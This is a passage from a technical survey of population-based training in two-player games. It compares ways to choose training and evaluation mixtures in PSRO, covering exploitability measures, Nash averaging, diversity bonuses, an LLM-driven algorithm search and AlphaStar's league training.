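Wang and colleagues therefore propose a consistency rule, which is to use the same evaluation rule for all the training methods being compared. The rule is meant for comparing populations. A designer who stops after round 2 is safer deploying the average player than the Nash mixture, because its exploitability is 1.5 instead of 2. But the designer could also have deployed the average player of double oracle's population, so the difference doesn't show which method trains better agents.

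### Results in two poker games

Wang and colleagues also tested the rule in Leduc poker and three-card Kuhn poker. They trained a neural network on 10,000 games to learn each response, and measured exploitability with an exact best-response calculation.

In Kuhn poker, evaluating fictitious play by its average player understated the quality of its population. The average player was still far from equilibrium after 100 rounds, while the Nash mixture improved much faster from about round 20 onwards. This means the population already contained the strategies needed for a better mixture, but averaging gave them too little weight. In Leduc poker, double oracle did better than fictitious play by either measure.

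Lanctot and colleagues introduced the projected replicator dynamics solver to keep every policy in the mixture. In Leduc poker, it seemed to beat double oracle clearly when scored with its own mixture. When Wang and colleagues scored both with the Nash mixture, the gap almost disappeared. When they scored both with the projected replicator mixture, the two were level at first, and the projected replicator run later pulled ahead by less than the original comparison had suggested.

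The two consistent comparisons gave somewhat different answers. The projected replicator mixture is probably the better one to evaluate with, because it found less exploitable mixtures than the Nash solver did, even in double oracle's own population. Wang and colleagues turn this into a procedure. They score each run with its own rule, see which rule gives the lowest curve, and then apply that rule to every run. If the curves cross, they use different rules for different stages of training.

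### The least exploitable mixture

The procedure looks for low scores because the ideal yardstick is the lowest score available. For a population P in a symmetric zero-sum game, it is

E(P) = min over σ of max over w of φ(w, σ),

where σ is any mixture of the population's members and w is any strategy in the full game. Wang and colleagues call the best σ the minimum-regret constrained profile, and Zhang and colleagues call the resulting number population exploitability. Anytime double oracle trains against the same mixture.

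In the three-strategy game, the least exploitable mixture after round 2 plays A 41% of the time and C 59%. Its exploitability is 1.22, which both B and C score against it, compared with 2 for the Nash mixture and 1.5 for the average player.

Unlike the others, this yardstick never gets worse when the population grows, and it reaches zero exactly when the population contains an equilibrium of the full game. The average player's score lacks the second property, since it is still 1.03 in round 4 of the table, after fictitious play has found B.

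A population's Nash mixture can be much more exploitable than other mixtures of the same strategies. Suppose Y beats X by 1, and a third strategy, not yet in the population, beats X by 2 and Y by 5. The Nash mixture of X and Y is all Y, which has an exploitability of 5. Always playing X has an exploitability of only 2, and the Nash mixture is the most exploitable mixture available. The gap can also be large in less contrived cases. Wang and colleagues drew five random populations of five strategies each from Kuhn poker. The Nash mixtures had total exploitability between 0.39 and 0.78, while the least exploitable mixtures they found had between 0.19 and 0.40.

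#### Why it is costly

Finding the least exploitable mixture means comparing many mixtures, and each comparison requires a best response from the full game. This is manageable when the whole game fits in a table, but in a large game each best response takes another training run.

Wang and colleagues tried a shortcut that needs only one best response per member. It replaces the mixture's exploitability with an upper bound, the weighted average of how much an opponent could gain against each member separately. This bound can be very loose, as it is for the even mixture of rock, paper and scissors. In a large game with random payoffs, almost every member loses to some strategy by nearly the maximum, so the bound is about the same for every mixture. They adjusted the method to reduce this problem, but the results were uneven. In one population of seven strategies, with payoffs between −1,000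 and 1,000, the lowest exploitability of any mixture was 95, compared with 575 for the shortcut's mixture and 491 for the Nash mixture.

The other approach is to train the mixture and its opponent together, as anytime PSRO does. *Simulation-Free PSRO* (Liu et al.) uses this method to choose the training mixture, adjusting the weights after each practice game.

An undertrained opponent makes any such estimate too low. Zhang and colleagues noticed this when using estimated population exploitability to choose between candidate agents. If a new agent gets almost no weight in the mixture, adding it can't have made the population much less exploitable, so a sharp fall in the estimate probably means the opponent was undertrained. They therefore also test the opponent against the old mixture. If it gains less than the earlier estimate, they add the shortfall to the new estimate, in full if the new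 agent has no weight and in part if it has some.

Choosing a mixture other than the least exploitable one makes a population look worse than it is, while a weak opponent makes it look better. A published figure that involves both errors could therefore be too high or too low.

#### Training mixtures under a common yardstick

Zhang and colleagues used population exploitability to compare training mixtures in 13-card Goofspiel, a game in which players bid cards for prizes. The game is too large to calculate this measure exactly, so they estimated it by training an opponent and a mixture together, with a large budget that they didn't count against the methods. The table shows averages over four runs.

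| Training method | After 19.2 million steps | After 76.8 million | After 153.6 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash mixture | 0.579 | 0.284 | 0.193 |
| Average player | 0.500 | 0.277 | 0.230 |
| Least exploitable mixture (anytime PSRO) | 0.404 | 0.223 | 0.191 |
| Global PSRO | 0.305 | 0.056 | 0.046 |

The average player was slightly ahead early on and the Nash mixture slightly ahead at the end, but the differences were about as large as the variation between runs. Projected replicator dynamics, which did well in Leduc poker, finished last among the standard rules at 0.366. Global PSRO, which chooses between several candidate agents, did far better than any fixed rule. In this game, checking whether each new agent improved the population mattered much more than choosing between the Nash mixture and the average player.

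All these methods learned their responses in the same way, so a ranking of their mixtures may not hold under another learning method. The survey *Policy Space Response Oracles* (2024) points out that the training mixture and the method of finding responses affect the result jointly.

### Scoring only against agents that already exist

Many researchers score a mixture against agents they already have instead of training new best responses, which takes more computation. *Iterative Empirical Game Solving via Single Policy Best Response* (2021), for example, measures how much a player could gain by switching to any policy generated in training or any policy in a fixed test set. If none of them does better than the mixture, the score is zero.

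The result is a lower bound on exploitability, and it would still be useful if it ranked methods correctly. Wang and colleagues checked whether it does in Leduc poker, where they could calculate exploitability exactly. They ran fictitious play, double oracle and projected replicator dynamics three times each, with 150 strategies per run, and pooled all 1,350 strategies per player.

Fictitious play had the highest exploitability in the full game but looked better in the pool. Wang and colleagues suggest that its agents are hard for the other methods' agents to exploit because they trained against a broad average. Their weaknesses remain, but no agent in the pool exploits them. Adding more runs of the same methods may not help, since those runs could easily miss the same exploiting strategies. The problem would be smaller in a transitive game, where the strongest agents in the pool are also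 the strongest overall.

### Relative population performance

Balduzzi and colleagues offer a way to compare two populations directly. Let the members of P play the members of Q, and let A be the table of results. Find an equilibrium in which one side chooses a mixture p of P and the other a mixture q of Q. The relative population performance of P against Q is the score

v(P, Q) = Σᵢⱼ pᵢ Aᵢⱼ qⱼ.

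Population P contains rock and paper, and population Q contains paper and scissors. When P plays Q, the equilibrium is 1/3 rock and 2/3 paper for P, and 2/3 paper and 1/3 scissors for Q, which gives P a score of −1/3. If each population instead computed its Nash mixture from its own games, P would play only paper and Q only scissors, and P would score −1.

The score v(P, Q) is the same whichever equilibrium the designer finds. If one skill rating per agent determines the results, the score compares the best agent in each population. If Q contained every strategy in the full game, v(P, Q) would be the negative of P's population exploitability, which is the ideal measure. Limiting the set of opponents reduces the computation needed.

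Because the opponents are limited, comparing two populations can't reveal either one's weakness to scissors if neither includes it. Comparisons can also be cyclic. If each population has only one member, the measure is the result of their match, so {paper} beats {rock}, {scissors} beats {paper} and {rock} beats {scissors}.

Relative population performance also doesn't measure how well a population can exploit mistakes. In the disc game, a small rock-paper-scissors trio ties with a much larger one around the same centre.

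### Nash averaging

Nash averaging rates individual agents. In Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues' version, the payoff matrix A contains the log-odds of each agent beating each other agent. The method finds the Nash mixture p\* that spreads probability most evenly, and agent i's rating is

nᵢ = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ p\*ⱼ,

its average score against that mixture. Marris and colleagues point out that this rediscovered an idea from voting theory, the maximal lottery, and extended it to any two-player zero-sum payoffs. Extensions to more players or to games that aren't zero-sum may lose the protection against duplicates.

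Every agent with positive weight in the Nash mixture has a rating of zero, so Nash averaging can't rank these agents against one another. The ratings can also change abruptly when the mixture does. In an example from Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, three agents in a cycle stay tied at zero until a growing advantage lets the first beat both of the others. At that point the second agent's rating drops from 0 to about −1.5.

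The same method can rate agents on tasks by treating the choice of tasks as the opponent's move. In 2018, Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues applied it to published scores of 20 agents on 54 Atari games. Several programs had beaten the human baseline on average score, but under Nash averaging the human tied for first. The Nash mixture put its weight on the games that were hardest for the best agents, and Balduzzi and colleagues concluded that the benchmark had too many games that suited the programs of the time.

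A designer could see this as a correction or a distortion. Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues warn that the mixture depends entirely on which agents and tasks are in the data, that the user loses control over the weights, and that the adversarial viewpoint may be wrong for some purposes, such as designing a training curriculum. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) adds that the method may judge agents on only a few tasks when data on many more is available. Because the method ignores copies of a task, a user also can't double a task's weight by including it twice.

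### A computer search over both rules

In *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models*, Li, Schultz and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to design one program that chooses the training mixture and another that chooses the evaluation mixture. The first version of both programs chose the average player. The model revised them through AlphaEvolve, a system that repeatedly has a language model edit a program and keeps the edits that score well.

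The score was the exploitability of the evaluation mixture after 100 rounds in four games: three-player Kuhn poker, Leduc poker, four-card Goofspiel and Liar's Dice with five-sided dice. Li and colleagues then tested the result on 14 more games. They calculated every best response and payoff exactly, so differences between methods couldn't come from noisy training.

Letting the search choose its own evaluation mixture did not let it game the score, because exploitability accounts for every strategy in the full game. A program could lower its exploitability only by finding a mixture that was harder to beat.

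#### SHOR-PSRO

The search produced a method that Li and colleagues named Smoothed Hybrid Optimistic Regret PSRO (SHOR-PSRO). Its core is a variant of regret matching, which keeps a running total of how much better each member would have done than the current mixture and plays the members in proportion to their positive totals. SHOR-PSRO blends the resulting mixture with one that favours whichever member is currently scoring best.

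The two programs use that core differently.

| | Training | Evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on the currently best members | falls from 30% to 5% over 75 rounds | 1% throughout |
| Bonus for members with little weight | small, and shrinking | none |
| Steps of regret matching per round | 1,000 to 5,000 | 8,000 to 15,000 |
| Mixture returned | average over all steps | last step only |

Li and colleagues then removed or swapped parts to see which ones mattered. Using the training program for both jobs lowered exploitability by about 5% in the test games and 40% in the four games used in the search. Using the evaluation program for both made it about 3.5 times higher in the test games. Removing the regret-matching core made it about 18 times higher. These are typical changes, calculated after dropping the top and bottom quarters of games, so the 40% figure depends on only two games.

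The complex asymmetric design was therefore no better than a single rule that returned a time average. The swaps don't prove that averaging was the reason, since the two programs also differed in the other ways listed in the table.

#### PM-PSRO

Li and colleagues next simplified the method by hand into Projection Matching PSRO (PM-PSRO), which uses one rule for both jobs. At each step, it calculates the score uᵢ of every member i against the opponent's current mixture and the plain mean ū of those scores over the population. It then updates a running total Rᵢ and the member's probability xᵢ:

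Rᵢ ← Rᵢ + (uᵢ − ū)

xᵢ = max(Rᵢ, 0) / Σⱼ max(Rⱼ, 0).

If no total is positive, all members get equal probability. The output is the average of x over all steps. The calculation takes 1,000 + 20(K − 1) steps for K members, or 2,980 for a population of 100.

Ordinary regret matching would subtract the current mixture's score instead of ū. In PM-PSRO, a member gains weight by outscoring the average member, which is the weakest of the three tests in the previous section. In the earlier population of rock, paper, scissors and a novice, scissors beats paper by 2 and the Nash mixture is 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 and 0. Against that mixture, the first three members score 0 and the novice scores −1, so the mean is −1/4. The totals for rock, paper and scissors therefore each rise by 1/4 per step, and these equal gains pull the mixture away from the equilibrium.

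PM-PSRO settles at about 48% rock, 22% paper and 30% scissors, which rock beats by about 0.08. Adding a second copy of the novice increases that margin to about 0.12. Duplicates therefore affect the rule's result, and the rule doesn't find the population's Nash mixture exactly. That isn't necessarily a disadvantage in a growing population, since the Nash mixture is often not the least exploitable one.

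PM-PSRO's exploitability was typically about 13% lower than SHOR-PSRO's in the test games, though about 9% higher in the games used for the search. Both methods were among the best three in all 18 games. They also beat the standard rules on random matrix games with three to five players, 1,000 games for each size. Li and colleagues left out two-player random games because, they say, an exact Nash solver would easily win there.

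#### What the study leaves open

Li and colleagues list several limitations. They report only one run of the search, and another run might have found something different. Three game families appear in both the search and the test games. People chose which parts to keep in the simplified version, and PM-PSRO has no proof of convergence. All the games were small enough for exact calculation, with fewer than 350,000 distinct decision situations, and the comparison didn't include methods based on neural networks.

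The study also seems to break the consistency rule. Li and colleagues note that standard PSRO uses one solver for both jobs, and they don't report rescoring the other methods' populations with a common mixture. PM-PSRO might therefore build better populations, or it might only choose better mixtures over similar populations.

The prompt gave the language model access to functions that calculate best responses in the full game, so it could have written a program that searched directly for the least exploitable mixture. Its final programs use only the payoff matrix, so Zhang and colleagues' worst-case theorem for such rules applies to PM-PSRO.

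### Choosing a pairing

Training against the average player and evaluating with the Nash mixture has several advantages. The average keeps every old opponent in training, and the Nash mixture then drops the weak agents that would otherwise make up much of the final mixture. In Kuhn poker, fictitious play scored much better when evaluated with the Nash mixture than with the average player. The Goofspiel results also suggest that training against the average doesn't necessarily produce a worse population. Training never has to wait for payoff measurements, though this approach doesn't necessarily reduce their number, because 100 agents have 4,950 pairs whether the designer measures them during training or at the end.

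The Nash mixture can be worse than the average player while the population is incomplete. In the three-strategy game, the exploitability of fictitious play's Nash mixture was 2 in rounds 2 and 3, while its average player's was 1.5 and then 1.37. A designer who has trained a strong opponent for each mixture can use whichever mixture does better.

The reverse pairing, training against the Nash mixture and evaluating with the average player, is harder to justify as a way to measure a population. Fictitious play's average relies on repeated strategies, but double oracle adds each strategy only once. In the three-strategy game, double oracle stops in round 3 with a complete population, and the average player's exploitability stays at 0.7.

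In this pairing, the average is more useful for checking whether each new agent has forgotten how to beat members with no weight. The designer should also look at the agent's lowest score against any single member.

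## Mixtures between the two, and the pursuit of diversity

Training against the average player wastes games on weak opponents, while the Nash mixture can leave out an opponent that a new agent has forgotten how to beat. Several training rules fall between the two, favouring strong members of the population but giving some weight to the rest. Other methods keep the Nash mixture and reward new agents for being different from the existing ones. League training, which the next section covers, instead picks opponents by how often the learner loses to them.

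### Keeping every member in play

The earlier population of R, P, S and W shows why the in-between rules can be useful. Agent Y beats R, P and S by 0.1 each and loses to W by 1, while agent V beats all four by 0.1. Both score 0.1 against the Nash mixture, which never uses W, so training against it does not favor V over Y. If W appears in 5% of games, V still scores 0.1 but Y scores only 0.045.

#### A floor on every probability

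Projected replicator dynamics, the solver that Lanctot and colleagues introduced, starts from a model of evolution in which strategies that score above average become more common. At each step, member k's probability xₖ changes according to

xₖ ← P(xₖ + δ xₖ (uₖ − u)),

where uₖ is the member's score against the opponent's current mixture, u is the score of the player's own current mixture and δ is a small step size. If any probability has fallen below the floor of γ/(K + 1), the projection P replaces the mixture with the nearest one that respects the floor. In a population of rock and paper with equal weights, paper scores 0.5 and rock −0.5, so a step of 0.1 moves paper to 52.5% and rock to 47.5%. Rock keeps losing weight until it reaches the floor.

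The floor is meant to stop agents from overfitting to the equilibrium. Lanctot and colleagues compared three solvers with a floor in Leduc poker, using the parallel version of their method. Replicator dynamics gave the lowest exploitability, but the solvers differed little in their winnings against fixed opponents. Consistent scoring later reduced the lead of replicator dynamics over double oracle in Leduc poker, and replicator dynamics did poorly in Goofspiel.

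#### A blend of Nash and uniform

A simpler rule draws from the Nash mixture with probability 1 − α and from the average player with probability α:

(1 − α) · Nash + α · uniform.

Wang, Shi and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Green Security Games with Real-Time Information*, used this blend in a game between a ranger and a poacher, after finding that responses to the Nash mixture alone tended to overfit to it. The two players move around a grid, the poacher sets snares, and each player can see the other's footprints only in its own square.

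A response to the blend may not beat the Nash mixture itself, so the algorithm keeps a new network only if it does at least as well against the unblended Nash mixture as every existing strategy does. If neither player's new network meets this condition, the algorithm discards both and trains again without the blend.

They chose α by running 16 rounds on two small maps and recording the ranger's best score against a poacher who responds perfectly.

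| α | 0 | 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map with random animal density | 0.60 | 0.43 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.44 |
| Map with clustered animal density | 0.12 | 0.39 | 0.64 | 0.37 | 0.04 |

A blend of α = 0.15 did best on both maps, but the results are noisy. On the random map, α = 0.1 did worse than no blend. On the clustered map, α = 0.15 scored 0.64 in these runs and 0.75 in a later comparison, a gap as large as some of the differences in the table. The evidence favours a small blend over none, but it doesn't show which value is best.

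#### Regularised solvers

A regularised solver computes an approximate equilibrium. One standard choice is the quantal response equilibrium, which McKelvey and Palfrey introduced in 1995 as a model of players who make mistakes. In its usual form, the probability of member k is proportional to exp(uₖ/τ), where uₖ is its score against the mixture and τ is a temperature. A temperature near zero gives a Nash mixture, and a very high one gives the average player.

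Wang and Wellman proposed another version in *Regularization for Strategy Exploration in Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (2023). They run replicator dynamics and stop early, once no member can gain more than a set amount λ against the current mixture. They reported that this rule outperformed existing ones in various games.

The rules look similar on a small population but respond differently to duplicates. The table shows how often each rule would use W in the population of R, P, S and W, and how often it would use W in total if there were seven copies of it. The figures for the floor leave out the agent in training.

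| Rule | One copy of W | Seven copies of W |
|---|---|---|
| Average player | 25% | 70% |
| Quantal response, τ = 0.5 | 4% | 24% |
| Floor, γ = 0.25 | 5% | 16% |
| Blend, α = 0.2 | 5% | 14% |
| Early stopping, λ = 0.05 | 5% | 5% |
| Nash mixture | 0% | 0% |

Copies do not affect early stopping, because R can gain exactly W's total share of the mixture, however many agents split that share. The other in-between rules keep some of the average player's sensitivity to duplicates.

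#### Fine-tuning against past opponents

The rules so far mix old opponents into all of training. Wright (2019), in *Stable Profiles in Simulation-Based Games via Reinforcement Learning and Statistics*, instead splits training into two stages. The new network trains first against the current Nash mixture, then against a mixture of the current and earlier Nash mixtures, with older ones weighted less. If each round back multiplies the weight by 0.7, the mixture from five rounds ago gets about 17% of the current one's weight.

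The program saves the network at the end of the first stage and at three points during the second. Of the four saved versions, it picks the one that scores best against the combined mixture, provided that version still improves on the current equilibrium. Wright puts the current mixture first because a strategy that can't beat it doesn't help the search, even if it does well against old opponents. In the running example, this rule would reject X, which loses to the Nash mixture by 0.2. It could also turn Y into V if the population had started from W, since the first Nash mixture would then have been all W.

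Wright, Wang and Wellman also published the method as *Iterated Deep Reinforcement Learning in Games* (2019). Wright tested it on two games in which an attacker tries to take over a computer network of about 30 nodes and a defender tries to stop it. Wright reports an improvement over plain double oracle, but from only two history-aware runs per game, compared with four or five plain runs. The comparison pooled the strategies from all the runs and measured each one against the pool's equilibrium, so it couldn't detect weaknesses that no agent in the pool had learned to exploit.

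### The gamescape and effective diversity

Balduzzi and colleagues wanted a population that covers all the strategic possibilities of a game, so that it can fully exploit a weak opponent as well as avoid losing to a strong one. To measure coverage, they treated each row of the payoff matrix as a point in space. The gamescape is the set of all points that mixtures of those rows can produce.

For rock-paper-scissors, the rows of the payoff matrix are (0, −1, 1), (1, 0, −1) and (−1, 1, 0), so the gamescape is a triangle. Any point with no negative coordinate represents a Nash mixture, because that mixture doesn't lose to any member of the population. The triangle's only such point is (0, 0, 0), which represents playing rock, paper and scissors equally often. In a transitive game, the gamescape is a straight line. Adding a duplicate agent, or one that plays like a mixture of the others, doesn't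 change the shape.

An agent that beats the Nash mixture always enlarges the gamescape, but so can a bad agent. Adding W to rock, paper and scissors turns the triangle into a solid with four corners, since no mixture of the other three loses to all of them. Balduzzi and colleagues did not want to reward agents for losing in new ways, so their measure of effective diversity counts only members with weight in the Nash mixture:

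d = Σᵢⱼ pᵢ pⱼ max(φ(wᵢ, wⱼ), 0).

Here p is the Nash mixture that spreads probability most evenly, and φ(wᵢ, wⱼ) is the score of member i against member j. The sum includes only winning scores. Rock, paper and scissors have an effective diversity of 1/3, with or without W. If one agent beats all the others, effective diversity is zero. In the disc game, three evenly spaced agents at the edge of a disc of radius 1 have an effective diversity of about 0.29, while three evenly spaced agents 0.1 from the centre have about 0.003, although both trios have an unbeatable Nash mixture.

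Effective diversity can fall when a useful agent joins the population. Adding Y to R, P, S and W lowers it from 0.33 to 0.14, because the Nash mixture then puts almost half its weight on Y, which wins only by small margins. Effective diversity is therefore a poor measure of progress on its own.

### Rectified Nash response

Rectified Nash response uses this idea to choose opponents. In each round, every member with weight in the Nash mixture becomes the starting point for a new agent. That agent trains only against the members its starting point beats or ties with, in proportion to their Nash weights. As a formula, the new agent v maximises

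Σⱼ pⱼ max(φ(v, wⱼ), 0),

so a loss costs nothing. Balduzzi and colleagues describe this as amplifying strengths and ignoring weaknesses.

The disc game shows why ignoring weaknesses might help. Three evenly spaced agents in this game act as rock, paper and scissors. Training rock against scissors pushes it 30 degrees from straight outward, training it against paper pushes it 30 degrees from straight inward, and training it against itself pushes it sideways. Under the Nash mixture, the three pushes cancel, which is why ordinary training stalls there. Dropping paper, which beats rock, leaves a push that moves rock away from the centre. When all three agents do the same, the triangle grows and its members win by larger margins.

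Training each agent only against opponents it loses to would instead shrink the triangle, because rock would become more like scissors, paper more like rock, and scissors more like paper.

#### The Blotto and Lotto experiments

Balduzzi and colleagues compared rectified Nash with other training methods on Colonel Blotto and a continuous variant. In Blotto, each player secretly divides ten coins among three areas. The player who places more coins in an area wins it, and the player who wins more areas wins the game. Because the network's output in Blotto is rounded to whole coins, they trained it by reinforcement learning.

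The second game, Differentiable Lotto, is smooth enough for an agent to improve by following the gradient of its score. Nine customers stand at random points in a square. Each agent places several servers on the square and divides one unit of resources among them, and customers go mostly to the nearest servers. An agent's score depends on how well its servers attract customers compared with its opponent's. Each agent must keep its servers a fixed distance apart on average.

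The researchers ran 1,000 games of Blotto and 500 of Lotto. They gave each method the same number of training runs, which matters because rectified Nash can use several in one round. They compared the finished populations by relative population performance, the score one population gets against another when both play their equilibrium mixtures.

Rectified Nash beat self-play, the average player and the Nash mixture in both Blotto and Lotto, across a wide range of budgets. The average player and the Nash mixture performed about equally. Self-play did worst when represented by its final agent. Keeping all its agents put it slightly ahead of those two methods in Blotto, but only narrowed the gap in Lotto.

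Rectified Nash was the only method under which the gamescape's area grew in every round. That is weaker evidence than the head-to-head results, because the method was designed to enlarge the gamescape. The head-to-head results don't show that the rectified populations were harder to exploit either, because relative population performance ignores strategies that neither population contains.

#### Narrow specialists and missed equilibria

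Balduzzi and colleagues themselves warn that rectified Nash can fail when every agent has a weakness no other agent shares, such as one opening it can't answer. The method can then keep adding agents that each exploit a single opponent. The gamescape keeps growing, but the population fills with specialists that have learned little about the game in general.

*Pipeline PSRO* raised the more basic objection that rectified Nash can fail to converge even in small games, and supported it with counterexamples and experiments. For example, suppose rock, paper and scissors beat one another by 1 as usual, and a fourth strategy, D, beats all three by 0.3. The only equilibrium is to play D. Starting from rock, the loop adds paper and then scissors. Rock then trains against an equal mix of itself and scissors. D would score 0.3 against that mix, but another copy of rock scores 0.5. The same thing happens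 to paper and scissors, so the loop adds copies forever and the population's exploitability stays at 0.3. The result is the same under the formula, which gives rock 1/3 and D 0.3.

Ordinary Nash response finds D in the next round, because D scores 0.3 against the even mixture and everything else scores zero. The losses that rectified Nash ignores make D the better choice in this game.

### What later methods count as diversity

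Later methods usually keep the Nash mixture as the opponent and add a diversity bonus to the training objective. The definition of diversity varies between methods.

Some diversity measures compare behaviour. *Unifying Behavioral and Response Diversity for Open-ended Learning in Zero-sum Games* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2021) proposes a behavioural bonus for reaching situations and taking actions that are rare under the current mixture. To estimate novelty, a network learns from existing play to imitate the outputs of a second network with fixed random weights. It imitates badly on unfamiliar data, so its error serves as the reward. A purely behavioural measure doesn't distinguish important differences from trivial ones. In a maze, one wrong turn can change the result completely, while many other changes don't matter.

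Other measures, such as effective diversity, compare payoffs. Another is the average number of agents selected by a random sampling process that tends to leave out similar ones. Liu and colleagues use the squared distance between the new agent's row of payoffs and the gamescape. If the population and its opponents are both {rock, paper}, the squared distance is 0 for a second copy of paper, 4.5 for scissors, and 1 for a novice that loses to both. A bonus for payoff diversity therefore also gives some credit for losing in a new way.

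Liu and colleagues combine the two kinds, with adjustable weights λ₁ and λ₂:

expected reward + λ₁ × behavioural diversity + λ₂ × payoff diversity.

To pursue the payoff part, their algorithm trains the agent a second time with altered opponent weights, putting more weight on opponents against which a higher score would move the agent's row further from the gamescape. This kind of diversity bonus therefore amounts to a change in the training mixture. They report the lowest exploitability among the methods they compared in matrix games and a continuous cyclic game, and the largest goal difference in a football simulator.

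A third approach measures how much of the policy space a population covers. PSD-PSRO (Yao et al., 2023) rewards a new policy for being far from every mixture of the existing ones. Yao and colleagues argue that earlier diversity measures are the wrong objective, and prove that a population can become more diverse by those measures without getting closer to an equilibrium. For example, adding W to a population that contains only paper turns the gamescape from a point into a line, but scissors still beats every mixture of the two by 1.

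Their own measure guarantees that population exploitability won't rise, but the same is true when any agent is added, including W, so a more distant policy isn't necessarily more useful. Whether diversity is worth pursuing also depends on the population's purpose. It helps a designer who wants to approach an equilibrium only if it lowers exploitability, while a designer who wants to beat weak opponents by large margins may accept diversity that doesn't lower it.

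### Trying many mixtures and keeping the best result

Zhang and colleagues tested the diversity bonus directly in 13-card Goofspiel. The table extends the earlier one and shows estimated population exploitability after 19.2 million and 153.6 million steps of play. The last column shows NeuPL, a method that stores all agents in a single network so that new ones can reuse old skills.

| Training mixture | Plain PSRO | With diversity bonus (PSD-PSRO) | Shared network (NeuPL) |
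|---|---|---|---|
| Nash mixture | 0.579 → 0.193 | 0.670 → 0.211 | 0.337 → 0.142 |
| Average player | 0.500 → 0.230 | 0.554 → 0.149 | 0.390 → 0.170 |
| Alpha-rank | 0.459 → 0.178 | 0.599 → 0.160 | 0.244 → 0.132 |
| Projected replicator dynamics | 0.667 → 0.366 | 0.739 → 0.309 | 0.563 → 0.334 |

The bonus made every mixture worse at the start, but by the end it had helped clearly with the average player, a little with two other mixtures and not at all with the Nash mixture. Sharing a network helped more consistently. None of these methods came close to Global PSRO, which fell from 0.305 to 0.046.

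Global PSRO trains a candidate response to each of 16 mixtures and keeps the response that would leave the population least exploitable. One of the mixtures is the Nash mixture, and the other 15 are drawn uniformly at random from all possible mixtures. A single network takes the mixture as an input and learns all 16 responses, using about as many games as one ordinary training run.

Random mixtures are useful because a best response usually stays the same over a region of mixtures. In the earlier three-strategy game, where B beats both A and C, the best response to the average player of a population of A and C is another copy of C. But B is the best response to any mixture that plays A less than 41% of the time. With 15 random mixtures, the chance that none falls in that range is less than one in 2,000. The selection step then picks B, because adding B makes the population unexploitable and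 adding another C changes nothing.

Zhang and colleagues proved that this approach can escape the games they had designed to defeat rules based only on the population's payoffs. For some of these games, the expected number of added strategies is at most

2 + 2S / (1 − (1 − c)^(K−1)),

where K is the number of mixtures in the pool and S is the number of strategies in the equilibrium. The constant c is a lower bound on the chance that one random mixture leads to a given missing equilibrium strategy. With K = 16, S = 3 and c = 0.1, the bound is about 10 strategies.

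The value of c depends on the game and could be tiny. Random mixtures also become less varied as the population grows. With 50 members, a random mixture has about a one in 560 trillion chance of giving a particular member more than half the weight, so most mixtures in the pool will spread their weight fairly widely, as the average player does. Always including the Nash mixture partly makes up for this. It also ensures that the method still reaches an equilibrium in every finite two-player zero-sum game, provided that responses are exact and ties are settled in favour of the Nash response. Rectified Nash doesn't guarantee this.

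In ablations on four smaller games, performance fell most when the pool was reduced to the Nash mixture alone or when the choice among the 16 responses was random. Using exact exploitability values instead of estimates helped only modestly, so the estimates were already good enough to guide the choice. A diversity bonus in the candidates' training helped most in Leduc poker, with smaller or inconsistent gains elsewhere. In Kuhn poker, the smallest game, plain Nash training was competitive and sometimes slightly better.

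These results favour using diversity to generate candidates and exploitability to choose between them. The comparison matched the amount of play but not the total computation, and Global PSRO chose its agents by an estimate of the same measure that the researchers used to judge it. That measure is the right one for approaching an equilibrium, but the experiments don't show whether the resulting populations are better at exploiting weak opponents, which was the original reason for growing the gamescape.

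## League training in StarCraft II

League training chooses an agent's opponents partly by how well the agent does against each of them. DeepMind developed it for AlphaStar, its StarCraft II program, and in 2019 published the largest test so far of the trade-off between training against strong opponents and training against old ones.

StarCraft II is a real-time war game. Each player picks one of three races (Protoss, Terran or Zerg), gathers resources, builds an army, and sees only the parts of the map near their own units. A game takes about ten minutes and thousands of actions. DeepMind's post *AlphaStar* (October 2019) reports that even fictitious self-play was not enough to produce strong agents.

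### Prioritised fictitious self-play

The replacement was prioritised fictitious self-play, which Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019), in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, define as follows. For a learner A, the program draws a stored opponent B from a set of candidates with probability

f(P[A beats B]) / Σ_C f(P[A beats C]),

where C runs over the candidates and f turns a win rate x into a weight. The default is f(x) = (1 − x)^p, which favours opponents that beat the learner. The exponent p controls how strongly. An alternative, f(x) = x(1 − x), favours evenly matched opponents.

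The table shows how often a learner would meet each of three stored opponents if it won 90%, 50% and 10% of its games against them.

| Rule | Opponent it beats 90% of the time | 50% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average player | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Hard, p = ½ | 16% | 36% | 48% |
| Hard, p = 1 | 7% | 33% | 60% |
| Hard, p = 2 | 1% | 23% | 76% |
| Evenly matched | 21% | 58% | 21% |

The hard weighting works well for the earlier example of agent Y, which narrowly beats R, P and S but always loses to the weak agent W. With p = 1, Y would play W in 43% of its games, compared with 25% under the average player and none under the original Nash mixture. Once Y learned to beat W every time, W's share would fall to zero, and it would rise again if Y forgot how to beat W. The even weighting would never choose W while Y lost every game to it, because x(1 − x) is zero when x is 0 or 1.

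Vinyals and colleagues describe the hard weighting as a smooth approximation to maximising the learner's worst result, whereas the average player maximises its mean result. If the league held only rock and paper, always playing paper would give the highest mean result but would only tie with paper. Playing paper two-thirds of the time and scissors one-third would give the highest worst-case result, scoring 1/3 against each. This score is also the population exploitability of rock and paper, and the two values are equal in general if the learner can randomise. As p grows large, prioritised sampling is therefore more like the least exploitable mixture than the Nash mixture.

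### Main agents and exploiters

The league had three kinds of learner, all of which started from a network trained to imitate human games. The program periodically froze a copy of each learner and added it to the league as a permanent opponent.

| Learner | Opponents | When it adds a copy | Reset to the imitation network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main agent | 35% current main agents, 50% prioritised sampling from all past players, 15% prioritised sampling from past main agents it can no longer beat and past main exploiters | every 2 billion steps | never |
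| Main exploiter | current main agents, or past copies of them (evenly matched weighting) when it wins too rarely to learn | when it beats all three main agents in over 70% of games, or after 4 billion steps | every time |
| League exploiter | prioritised sampling from all past players | when it beats every player in over 70% of games, or after 2 billion steps | 25% of the time |

If a main agent has no forgotten opponents or strong exploiters to face, the 15% goes to self-play.

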